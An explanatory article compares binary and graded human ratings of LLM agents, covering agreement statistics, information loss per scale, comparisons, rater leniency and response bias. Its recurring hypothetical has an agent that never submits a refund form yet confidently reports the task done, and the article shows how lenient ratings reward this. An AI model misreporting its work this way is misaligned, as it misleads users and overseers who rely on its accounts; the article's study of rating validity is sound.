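# Binary and graded human ratings for LLM agents, and the gap between lay and expert raters

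## What quantitative human feedback on an agent is

Quantitative human feedback is a score that a person gives to something an AI system did. With a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people usually score a single answer. An LLM agent pursues a task over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking site and reading what they return, so a person who scores an agent judges a chain of actions and its final result. The score can be a yes or no, or a grade on a scale, and developers use it to train agents and to find out how good they are. How much they can learn from it depends on the scale and on the rater, since a customer and a specialist can score the same work in opposite ways.

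### Agents, runs and rewards

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits such a system into the model and the harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls external tools, keeps track of the state and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without human guidance. A score for the agent covers both parts together, so a reader cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model chose badly or the harness garbled a tool's reply.

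Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and the traveller asks an agent to get her to her destination the same evening and claim her money back. Over 12 steps, the agent looks up the old booking, searches for later flights, buys a seat with another airline and sends the new itinerary. In step 9 it opens the first airline's refund form but never submits it. In its closing summary, the agent confidently states that everything is settled. The traveller reads the summary and gives five stars. A travel specialist checks the bookings and the refund status, gives two stars and marks the run as failed.

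A run, or trajectory, is everything the agent did on one task, from the request to the final state. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) represents it as τ = {g, (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)}, where g is the goal, each o is something the agent observed, each a is the action it took next, and T is the number of steps (here, 12).

The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a function π(a | h) that gives a probability to each possible action a, given the history h of the run so far. For an LLM agent, the policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters, and an action is mostly text, such as a command to a tool. Training changes the parameters, which changes the probabilities. For example, a developer who wants an agent to file refunds would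 want training to make "submit the form" the likely next action whenever the form is open.

The reward is the number that training tries to maximize. The survey's general definition allows a reward after every step and sums them, discounting later ones, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ usually between 0 and 1. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement* uses a single reward, r = R(τ), given at the end of the run, which it calls the typical case for agents. The traveller's star rating is a reward of this second kind, since it is one number for all 12 steps.

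Games come with a score, but there is no formula for how well an agent handles a travel problem. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that for many real tasks, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task. Developers therefore often collect human feedback and use it to train a reward model, which predicts the score a person would give. These predictions then serve as the reward. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function may not exist when quality is purely a matter of taste. In the flight example, whether the refund went in is a fact, but the choice between a late direct flight and an earlier one with a change is partly a preference, and the traveller is the authority on that preference.

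### Scores, comparisons, critiques and corrections

Binary feedback has two values, such as thumbs up or down, pass or fail, or accept or reject. A graded rating is an absolute score with three or more ordered levels, such as one to five stars. The two are mathematically the same, because each is a function that assigns a piece of behaviour a number from a fixed set V. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines rating feedback this way and uses a graded scale, V = {1, 2, …, 10}, in its experiments. Setting V = {−1, 1} makes the feedback binary.

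A comparison records which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or that they are equal, but gives neither an absolute score. If two runs both fail to file the refund, a rater can still prefer the one with the shorter layover, and the record will not show that both failed. The same paper attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier to give than absolute scores.

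People can also give feedback through words or actions. If a traveller tells the agent "You forgot the refund", that is a critique. If she opens the refund form and submits it herself, that is a correction. Both show where the agent went wrong, which a two-star rating does not.

Surveys of feedback for LLM agents draw the borders between these types differently. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, sort by what the person does:

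- evaluative feedback assesses the output, by binary verdict, scalar rating or preference ranking;
- corrective feedback edits or fixes it;
- guidance consists of instructions, demonstrations and critiques;
- implicit feedback is whatever the agent infers from the person's behaviour, such as clicks and purchases.

They describe evaluative feedback as easy to collect in bulk but not specific about what to improve, and corrective feedback as highly informative but laborious for the user to give.

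*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) divides human feedback into instructional, corrective and preference-based classes, with no class for ratings. Its overview of methods has a separate column for whether the feedback is language or a number, and the numerical methods appear under different classes. TAMER, in which a human trainer sends an agent numerical signals about its behaviour, is under corrective feedback, although the E in its name stands for "evaluative", and learning from pairwise choices is under preferences.

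The scheme of Zou and colleagues is more useful for anyone interested in scores, because it groups thumbs and stars together and separates them from critiques. It also adds two properties that matter for agents, scope and timing. Feedback can be holistic, with one judgement for the whole run, or target a segment such as a single step, and it can come before, during or after the task. The traveller's five stars are holistic and come afterwards, so they take her almost no effort to give, but they arrive too late to save the refund and do not identify step 9.

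### Where the question came from

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi et al., 2023) separates quantitative feedback (binary scores, ratings and relative scores) from qualitative feedback in words. Xi and colleagues write that binary feedback is "often easy to collect", but may "oversimplify user intent" because it leaves out intermediate cases. Researchers turned to ratings with more levels to capture those cases. But users and experts may differ significantly on multi-level ratings, which suggests to Xi and colleagues that this way of labelling "might be inefficient or less reliable".

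The warning rests on one cited study, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), which concerned machine-translated product titles on eBay and involved no agent. This is weak evidence for a general statement about how people should score agents.

The argument also fails to separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the rater. A gap between users and experts on a five-star scale is not by itself evidence against having five levels. On a binary scale, the traveller in the flight example would still have given a thumbs up and the specialist a thumbs down. To show that the scale contributes to the gap, a study would need to have both groups rate the same behaviour on both scales and find a smaller gap on the binary one. Even then, the gap might be smaller only because the binary scale hides disagreements that remain.

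### Who rates, and for what purpose

Three groups of people supply scores. A lay user is the person the agent works for and has no special training in the task's domain or in rating. An annotator, who may or may not know the domain, is someone a developer or researcher recruits to rate outputs under written instructions. A domain expert is professionally competent in the subject of the task, such as a travel specialist for bookings or a physician for a medical question. Publications use the word "expert" loosely, so it helps to check what competence it refers to. The experts in the eBay study were bilingual annotators, and Kreutzer and colleagues themselves put the word in quotation marks.

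A rater's expertise is separate from the effort they put into feedback. Zou and colleagues divide the people who work with agents into "lazy" users, who supply a verdict or a number, and "informative" users, who demonstrate, refine or take over part of the work. A travel specialist who only ticks "fail" is a lazy user, however much she knows. The developer can trust her verdict on the refund more than the traveller's star rating because she checked the refund, but still has to find out what went wrong.

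Reliability is how far repeated ratings of the same item agree, between raters or within one rater over time. Validity is how far a rating reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose twenty travellers read the same confident summary from an agent and all give it five stars. Their ratings are perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of whether the agent finished the job. They may still be a valid measure of how satisfied people feel when they close the app, which some developers want to know. The annotator-expert gap is the systematic difference between the scores that lay users or ordinary annotators give and those that domain experts give to the same outputs.

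The harm from an inaccurate score depends on how the developer uses it. In evaluation, the score doesn't change the agent's policy, but it contributes to an average or a pass rate that informs decisions such as whether to release the agent. Averaging over many runs largely cancels random errors in single ratings, but it doesn't remove leniency that the raters share. In training, the score becomes a reward or is used to train a reward model, so it changes what the agent does next time. Giving the flight run five stars makes the agent more likely to repeat the whole sequence, including the unfiled refund and the confident summary. If the developer then evaluates the agent with ratings from similar travellers, the agent will appear to have improved.

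### Measuring agreement

Researchers report agreement between raters with half a dozen statistics, which can give very different values for the same data. The table below shows invented ratings of six runs by one traveller and one specialist. Run 1 is the flight example. A rating of four stars or more counts as a pass.

| Run | Traveller's stars | Specialist's stars | Traveller's verdict | Specialist's verdict |
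|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | pass | fail |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | pass | pass |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | fail | fail |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | fail | fail |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | pass | pass |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same answer. It is 67% (4 out of 6) for the verdicts and 17% (1 out of 6) for the stars. The measure is easy to understand, but it makes agreement look higher on short scales, because two people answering at random agree more often when there are only two possible answers.

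Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The traveller passes 4 of 6 runs and the specialist passes 2 of 6. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 4/6 × 2/6 and both would fail it with probability 2/6 × 4/6, so pₑ = 0.44 and κ = (0.67 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

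Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of ratings per item, and the raters can differ from item to item. It computes chance agreement from the pooled answers of all raters. Half of the 12 verdicts in the table are passes, so pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and κ = 0.33. Both kappas in their basic form ignore order, so with star ratings, a five against a four counts as the same amount of disagreement as a five against a one.

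Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings and any number of raters, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. With squared differences in stars, the average disagreement is 2.17 within the six pairs and 4.17 across all possible pairs of the 12 ratings, so α = 0.48. For the verdicts alone, α = 0.39.

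The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the runs rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions, and readers need to know which one a paper used because the results can differ. The traveller averages 4.0 stars and the specialist 2.8. The single-rater version for absolute agreement counts that gap as disagreement and gives 0.56. The single-rater version for consistency ignores a constant difference in leniency and gives 0.74.

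Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the scores. It runs from −1 for reversed orders, through 0 for no association, to 1 for identical orders. Here it is also 0.74, with tied runs sharing the average of their ranks. If one rater always gave exactly one star more than another, ρ would be 1, but the two could still disagree about which runs pass.

Six runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of statistic. A developer who wants to rank several agents can tolerate a lenient rater and may use ρ. A developer who uses users' verdicts to decide which runs count as successes needs agreement on the verdicts themselves, and 0.40 is a poor result for that purpose. The scale matters as much as the statistic. Run 1 accounts for 9 of the 13 points of squared disagreement in stars, but among the verdicts it counts the same as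 run 3, where the raters differed by one star.

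## Choosing a scale and what each one discards

In the table of invented ratings, the specialist failed both run 1 and run 3, although she gave one two stars and the other three. Every scale gives the same rating to some runs that a rater could tell apart. How much information is lost depends on the number of levels, where the boundaries between them lie, and how evenly raters use them.

### The latent-quality model

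Statisticians often describe ratings with a latent-quality model, which assumes that each run has a quality q on a continuous line that nobody can observe directly. A rater perceives x = q + ε, where ε is noise, such as the effect of a bad mood or an overlooked detail. She reports the interval in which x falls. On a five-star scale, four cut-points (t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < t₄) divide the line into five intervals, and she gives three stars if x lies between t₂ and t₃. A binary verdict needs only one cut-point, and she approves the run if x lies above it.

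Noise makes repeated verdicts more informative. If the noise is normally distributed, about 69% of raters will approve a run whose quality is half a standard deviation above the cut-point, and 84% will approve one a full standard deviation above it, so the share of approvals shows which run is better. With no noise and a common cut-point, every rater would approve both runs, so adding raters would not help tell them apart.

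In practice, people's thresholds differ. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2026), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, analyse a version of the model without noise, in which a user likes an item whenever its score exceeds her threshold. One user's verdicts sort the items into only two bins, so a finer ranking needs users with different thresholds. But the analyst doesn't know those thresholds, and Villemaud and colleagues show that estimating each new user's threshold takes most of the effort of producing the ranking.

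The model usually assumes that the noise averages out to zero. The traveller's error in the flight example does not average out, because anyone who reads only the confident summary will overrate the run. The calculations below therefore describe only what a scale discards from one rater group's judgements, not whether those judgements are valid.

### How many bits a rating carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a set of ratings is the average number of bits per rating, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of ratings at level k. It is highest when raters use all levels equally, which gives 1 bit for a binary verdict and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for five stars.

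Ratings often bunch near the top. Suppose an agent's users give five stars to 70% of runs, four to 15%, three to 5%, two to 3% and one to 7%. The entropy is then 1.41 bits, which is 61% of the maximum for five levels and equal to the entropy of 2.7 equally used levels. If the developer counts four and five stars as a pass, 85% of runs pass and the entropy drops to 0.61 bits. Adding levels doesn't mean that raters will use them. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) measured this for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 101 possible scores, two of the judges used the equivalent of only 9 and 12 levels.

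Entropy also counts noise as information. A rater who chose stars by rolling a fair five-sided die would reach the full 2.32 bits without revealing anything about the agent. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, deal with this by using mutual information, I(π; R), which is the number of bits that a rating R provides on average about the user's preference π. Nobody can observe π, so they look at cases where the same user rated the same item twice. Under two assumptions, the information that one rating gives about the other is a lower bound on what a rating gives about the preference:

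I(R₁; R₂) ≤ I(R; π)

The first assumption is that only the user's preference connects her two ratings. If she remembers her earlier answer and repeats it, the scale looks more informative than it is. The second assumption is that her preference stays the same between ratings. If it changes, the scale looks less informative than it is.

Kluver and colleagues used existing film ratings to obtain 0.423 bits per rating for a two-point scale, 0.825 for a six-point scale and 0.813 for a ten-point scale. All three are far below the theoretical limits of 1, 2.58 and 3.32 bits. The six-point scale carried almost twice as much information as the two-point scale, and the ten-point scale added nothing further. They combined these results with timings from a separate study and estimated 0.108 bits per second for two points and 0.188 for ten. That works out to about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating, so the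 ten-point scale took users little extra time.

This evidence is indirect because the figures are lower bounds, and one scale's bound may be closer to the true value than another's. Kluver and colleagues proposed a direct test, assigning users to different scales and having them rate the same films twice, but had not run it. Users have also already seen the films they rate, whereas a specialist rating an agent run may need ten minutes to check the bookings and the refund. The extra half second it takes to choose among several levels is then hardly a reason to give her only two.

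### How much a scale reveals about average quality

A developer comparing two versions of an agent wants to know the average quality of each version's runs. Suppose perceived quality x across runs and raters follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Three steps give the share of information about μ that remains after x is grouped into levels.

1. A level with lower cut a and upper cut b receives a share p = Φ(b − μ) − Φ(a − μ) of the ratings, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z.
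2. If μ rises slightly, some ratings enter the level across its lower cut and others leave it across its upper cut. The share p changes at the rate φ(a − μ) − φ(b − μ), where φ is the height of the curve.
3. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number, is the sum over all levels of this rate squared, divided by p. If the developer could see x itself, the Fisher information would be exactly 1.

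The share that survives is therefore

Σ (φ(lower cut) − φ(upper cut))² / p

with cuts measured from the mean, and φ = 0 at the open ends of the scale. For a binary cut at the mean, φ(0) = 0.399 and each level receives half of the ratings, so the share is 2 × 0.399² / 0.5 = 0.64. The table gives results for other scales, including the invented star ratings from above. Its last column shows how many ratings are as informative as 100 direct observations of x.

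| Scale | Ratings per level, lowest first | Information kept | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, cut at the mean | 50%, 50% | 64% | 157 |
| Binary, cut 1 standard deviation below | 16%, 84% | 44% | 228 |
| Binary, cut 1.5 standard deviations below | 7%, 93% | 27% | 372 |
| Three levels, best cuts | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% | 123 |
| Five levels, best cuts | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% | 109 |
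| Five levels, invented skewed ratings | 7%, 3%, 5%, 15%, 70% | 64% | 156 |

A binary verdict is surprisingly informative when about half of the runs pass, but much less so when nearly all of them do. An agent with 93% approval needs more than twice as many verdicts as one with 50% approval for an equally precise estimate. A five-star scale doesn't solve this if most users pick five stars, because the skewed ratings keep no more information than a binary verdict that about half of the runs pass. Converting those ratings to pass or fail at four stars would further reduce the share of information kept, to 43%.

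A developer can move the cut between pass and fail by changing the question. "Would you have done anything differently?" sets a higher bar than "Are you satisfied?" and should bring a 93% approval rate closer to 50%. A more even split is better for estimating an average, but a developer who mainly wants to know how often the agent does something disastrous needs a cut that separates disastrous runs from all others, even if 99% of runs pass.

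This calculation assumes that the scale doesn't affect the noise. If people use five levels less consistently than two, the noise grows and five levels lose part of their advantage. With n ratings, the variance of the estimated mean is roughly σ² / (n × share kept), where σ² is the variance of perceived quality. Five well-placed levels keep a share of 0.92 and a central binary cut keeps 0.64, so the five levels lose their whole advantage if they raise σ² by about 45% (0.92 / 0.64).

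If all the ratings concern one run, σ² is all noise, and the noise variance has to rise by 45% for the two scales to tie, which makes the typical error 20% larger. If half of σ² comes from real differences between runs, the noise variance has to rise by 89%. Five well-placed levels remain better than a binary cut that 93% of runs pass until σ² has more than tripled. How much noise extra levels add has to be measured. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), citing psychometric research, puts the best number of categories for human respondents at five to seven.

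The same factor of 1.45 applies to the number of ratings. If a thumbs button gets 45% more responses than a five-star scale, the thumbs are as informative as the stars, even when users spread their ratings well over all five levels.

### What the formats lose in the flight example

The specialist failed the flight run, in which only the refund was missing. She would also fail a run in which the agent bought a ticket for the wrong day and never looked for the refund form. Binary feedback gives both runs the same rating, so an update to the agent that turned every serious failure into a near miss would not change the pass rate.

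A graded rating can separate the two, with two stars for the near miss and one for the disaster. But it doesn't show where the rater draws the line between grades. The specialist may never give more than two stars when part of the job is missing, while a colleague who sees the run the same way gives three because the traveller arrived on time. The steps between grades also have no fixed size. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that a score of 1 out of 5 doesn't mean that something is five times less good than a score of 5. But a developer who averages stars treats the step from one to two as equal to the step from four to five.

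Neither a binary nor a graded rating shows which step failed or why. If an agent completes a rebooking but misses the refund, both formats combine the two results into a single number. It helps to ask about each result separately. The question "Did the agent submit the refund claim?" has only two possible answers, so a yes or no loses no information, and a grade would add only noise.

### Absolute scores against comparisons

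Comparisons avoid the problem of raters setting different cutoffs between ratings, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two runs is better. But comparisons might seem to contain less information than scores. Sorting scores turns them into comparisons, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can never add information.

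Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this reasoning in seven experiments on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each, they randomly assigned 100 people to a scoring or a comparing version of the same task, such as estimating the distance between two cities or rating advertising taglines. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted errors. People who compared directly made fewer errors in all seven tasks. For city distances, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted scores. Their median time was also 27% to 73% shorter across the tasks, although each comparison covered two items.

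The inequality doesn't apply here, because people don't seem to compare two things by first scoring each one. Asking for a comparison therefore produces new data with less noise. The advantage was smaller where the task was closer to judging an agent's work. The error rates were 29% and 31% for taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of search results. These two tasks had no correct answers, so the "errors" are disagreements between raters.

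A comparison has less noise but yields at most one bit, so Shah and colleagues also asked which method gives better estimates overall. They assume that scores equal true quality plus normal noise with variance σ_c². For comparisons they use the Thurstone model, in which a rater perceives the difference between two qualities plus normal noise with variance σ_o² and reports only its sign. With n judgements of d items, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is dσ_c²/n for scores. For comparisons it lies between

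0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

where κ depends on how widely the qualities vary relative to the noise. Both methods improve at the same rate as n grows, so the better choice depends on the noise and not on the number of items or judgements. However, κ is never larger than 1/4, which makes the upper bound at least 400,000 times the lower one. Except in extreme cases, a developer can't use the theorem to tell which method will win.

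Shah and colleagues more usefully advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. They also drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the true values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), while the two methods had nearly the same error for counting spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350).

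None of these tasks involved long outputs. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 crowd workers judge ten paintings by several methods and then choose the ranking that best matched their taste. The workers preferred the ranking from their pairwise comparisons 243 times and the one from their star ratings 107 times. But comparing every pair took 45 judgements, while the star ratings took ten. Comparing two paintings takes seconds, but to compare two agent runs a rater has to keep two chains of a dozen steps in mind.

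A developer can reduce this burden by choosing the pairs well. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), an extended version of the work by Shah and colleagues, shows that if raters compare every item with one fixed reference item, the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of items, which is the slowest growth possible. If they instead compare the items in a chain, first with second and second with third, the error grows at least with the cube. For an agent, the reference could be a run that the rater already knows well.

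Whitfill and Slocum recently proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model, which is a reason to keep some absolute information. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another has slightly better style on two other prompts. The stylish model wins two comparisons to one, because comparisons don't record how much each win matters. A thumbs-down doesn't record severity either, so a missing refund counts the same as a missed trip.

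Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better of two responses. Five labellers gave over 25,000 amounts, which took an estimated 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This shows that the amounts aren't pure noise, but the first model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The labellers also never paid anything, and they judged single chatbot responses.

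*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* shows that people's scores can improve an estimate even when their use of the scale is distorted in unknown and arbitrary ways. Many researchers believe that only the order of each person's scores is useful when the distortions are unknown.

In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) recommend collecting both ratings and comparisons, although they report that most published results favour comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so ratings and comparisons inform the same scores. In simulations where all 100 items mattered equally and both kinds of judgement cost the same, ratings, comparisons and an even mix performed about equally well.

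Mixing ratings and comparisons helped when accuracy at the top mattered most and a comparison cost several times as much as a rating. The simulated developer first collected ratings, then spent the rest of the budget mostly on comparisons between the leading items. In one setting with binary answers, the weighted correlation with the true scores was around 0.6 for either method alone and above 0.9 for the mix. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget did about as well. Mixing helped because, as with the off-centre cut in the table, all excellent items lie far above the neutral point and nearly all get a thumbs up, so binary ratings barely separate them. But the simulation follows the model's own assumptions and includes no human ratings.

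### Which conditions favour which scale

People did not score LLM agent runs in any of these studies, so the conditions below are based on the calculations and on evidence from films, perception tasks and single responses.

- **A binary verdict** suits questions of fact, such as whether the agent submitted a form. It also works well for overall quality when roughly half of the runs pass, or when a simpler button brings in at least 45% more ratings.
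- **Three levels** are a good compromise when the developer needs to separate near misses from disasters. They keep 81% of the information with well-placed cuts, and users have only one more option to consider than with a binary verdict.
- **Five levels** are better when raters have already spent time examining the run, spread their scores over the whole scale and share an understanding of what each level means. The analysis also has to make use of the levels. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found in a survey on social attitudes that a trained method of combining answers was much better than plain averaging on a five-point scale, but barely better on a binary one.
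- **Comparisons** are worth their extra cost when most runs are good and the developer has to choose between the best ones, or when raters differ widely in strictness. They can't replace an absolute score in a decision about release, since both agents may be bad.

If a developer is unsure, a graded rating is safer because she can convert grades into verdicts later but can't recover grades from verdicts. The converted verdicts may still differ from those raters would have given directly, as the converted comparisons did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. A developer who needs both can ask the specialist for a yes or no on the refund and a grade for the whole run.

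## Collecting ratings that are consistent

Even a well-chosen scale gives poor data if one rater's three stars mean the same as another's five, or if only annoyed users answer. A developer can prevent some of these problems by carefully wording the question and choosing the raters, and can correct some afterwards. The studies that measured these problems used translations, paintings and conversations with chatbots, so their figures are only a rough guide to agent runs.

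### Wording and anchors

At the end of each conversation in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon chatbot competition, users answered one question on a scale from 1 to 5, "how much would you like to speak with this bot again" (*Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, 2020). Their answers did not correlate with the feedback they had voiced during the conversation, and partly reflected their personalities. *Sounding Board* (2018), which describes one of the bots, reports that more extraverted users gave higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.20. A traveller's wish to use an agent again would be an equally poor guide to whether it filed her refund claim. It would be better to ask her "Did the agent do everything you asked for?", provided that she can check.

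Raters also need to know how to weigh different faults. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked students to rate translations from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) without further criteria. The students found it hardest to weigh different types of error and to rate long sentences with few but essential mistakes. Annotators face the same problem with the flight run, where they have to weigh eleven sound steps against one missing refund.

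An anchor is a description or an example that fixes the meaning of a level. For rebooking tasks, a developer could write:

- 1 star: the traveller does not reach her destination in time.
- 2 stars: she does, but part of the task is missing.
- 3 stars: everything is done, at an avoidable cost or delay.
- 4 stars: everything is done, with a small blemish.
- 5 stars: there is nothing to improve.

Raters can still score very differently when they have anchors. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on criteria such as composition. They had a rubric describing every level and could look up reference paintings for each one at any time. Individual specialists' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were ones or fives ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may reflect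 real differences between the paintings, because each specialist judged only one of three kinds. The study had no group without anchors, so it can't show how much the anchors helped.

A strict definition of the top score also does not keep ratings from clustering there. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, told crowd workers to give a 7 only to chatbot responses they could not think how to improve. The workers still gave a 7 to a large share of the responses, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4. GPT-3.5, a language model given the same guidelines, gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of the responses.

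Lenient raters would also produce the high ratings that Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot was good. To check for leniency, a developer can mix in runs with a known fault, such as one where the agent claims to have filed a refund but didn't. If these runs also get top marks, the raters are too lenient or aren't checking.

### Who answers, and when

Most users rarely rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They could click thumbs up or down on every reply, but did so for only about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports higher rates for the public deployment of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, where 31% of users gave some feedback and 19% of conversations contained at least one reaction. Users gave a thumbs up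 to 2.6% of the bot's messages and a thumbs down to 2.2%.

Asking users directly seems to get more ratings. In *Sounding Board*, users rated 43% of conversations with three or more turns. But people chatting with a speaker at home may also be more patient than programmers at work, which may explain part of the difference.

With so few ratings, the true averages depend almost entirely on the opinions users didn't give. BlenderBot's users might have liked anywhere from 2.6% to 97.8% of its messages. Sounding Board averaged 3.65 in the conversations that users rated, but its average over all conversations could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.4. The ends of these ranges are extreme cases, but collecting more ratings at the same response rate would not narrow the ranges.

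Suppose an agent satisfies 800 of 1,000 travellers. If 1% of the satisfied travellers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer gets 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. The measured approval rate is then 44%, although 80% of travellers were satisfied, and it would still be 44% with a million travellers. If a redesign made the rating button easier for dissatisfied users to find, the approval rate would fall even if the agent were no worse.

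The thumbs ratings that users do give are also noisy. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), crowd workers who reviewed users' reactions agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

The best remedy is to choose runs at random, ask those users directly, and send a reminder. A developer learns more about the typical run when half of 200 randomly chosen users answer than when 1% of all users do. The developer can also compare users who answered with those who didn't on facts known for every run, such as whether the traveller changed the booking herself the next day.

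Ratings can also come from the messages users already write. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used an automatic method to find feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one chat dataset and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. *Reading Between the Lines* scored the sentiment of users' messages, which covered about 67% of conversations, all except those with a single user message. That is much better coverage than 2%, but a program has to turn the words into a score, and users who leave without responding are still missing.

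A rating can cover only what the user knows when she gives it. When the traveller closes the app, she knows how pleasant the agent was to use, but it may be weeks before she knows whether the refund arrived. A developer can ask about the experience immediately and about the result after the money should have arrived.

### Standardising each rater's scores

If some annotators are lenient or avoid the ends of the scale, a developer can correct for this by standardising. She replaces each rating r with

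z = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean of that annotator's ratings and s is their standard deviation. The result shows how far above or below the annotator's own average a run lies. The table applies this to invented ratings from two annotators.

| Run | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator | Lenient, standardised | Strict, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
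| C | 4 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The lenient annotator's ratings have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the strict annotator's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. They differ by three stars on run C, but both rate it among their worst runs, and their standardised scores differ by only 0.41. Standardising the ratings raises Krippendorff's alpha from 0.09 to 0.74.

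Standardising assumes that all annotators saw runs of about the same quality. If an annotator's scores are low because she received the hardest tasks, standardising removes a real difference in quality, so developers should assign runs at random. A developer comparing two versions of an agent should compute each annotator's mean m and standard deviation s from her ratings of both versions together. If the developer standardises each version separately, both will average zero and the difference between them will disappear.

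For the same reason, standardised scores can't show whether the agent is good enough to release, and standardising travellers and specialists separately would hide any difference between their average scores. The method also doesn't work for a customer who rates only one run.

### Whether people agree more on ratings or on comparisons

Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to find out how to collect reliable feedback after the eBay study failed to improve translations with users' star ratings. They used 800 English translations of German sentences from TED talks, grouped into 400 pairs. The two translations in each pair were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated single translations on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose the better translation in each pair or "no preference". The researchers showed 200 of the translations and 100 of the pairs twice to measure how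 consistent each student was.

| Measure | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Alpha between raters, standardised | 0.28 | not possible |
| Average alpha within one rater | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation error (size) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well whether they gave ratings or made comparisons. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing, but there were so few of them that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Standardising the scores improved agreement on the ratings. Comparisons can't be corrected this way because they contain no absolute scores.

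The researchers then trained one reward model on the standardised ratings, averaged across raters, and another on the comparisons. They measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with translation error, the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into a human reference. They also used each reward model to train the translation system. BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, rose more with the reward model trained on ratings.

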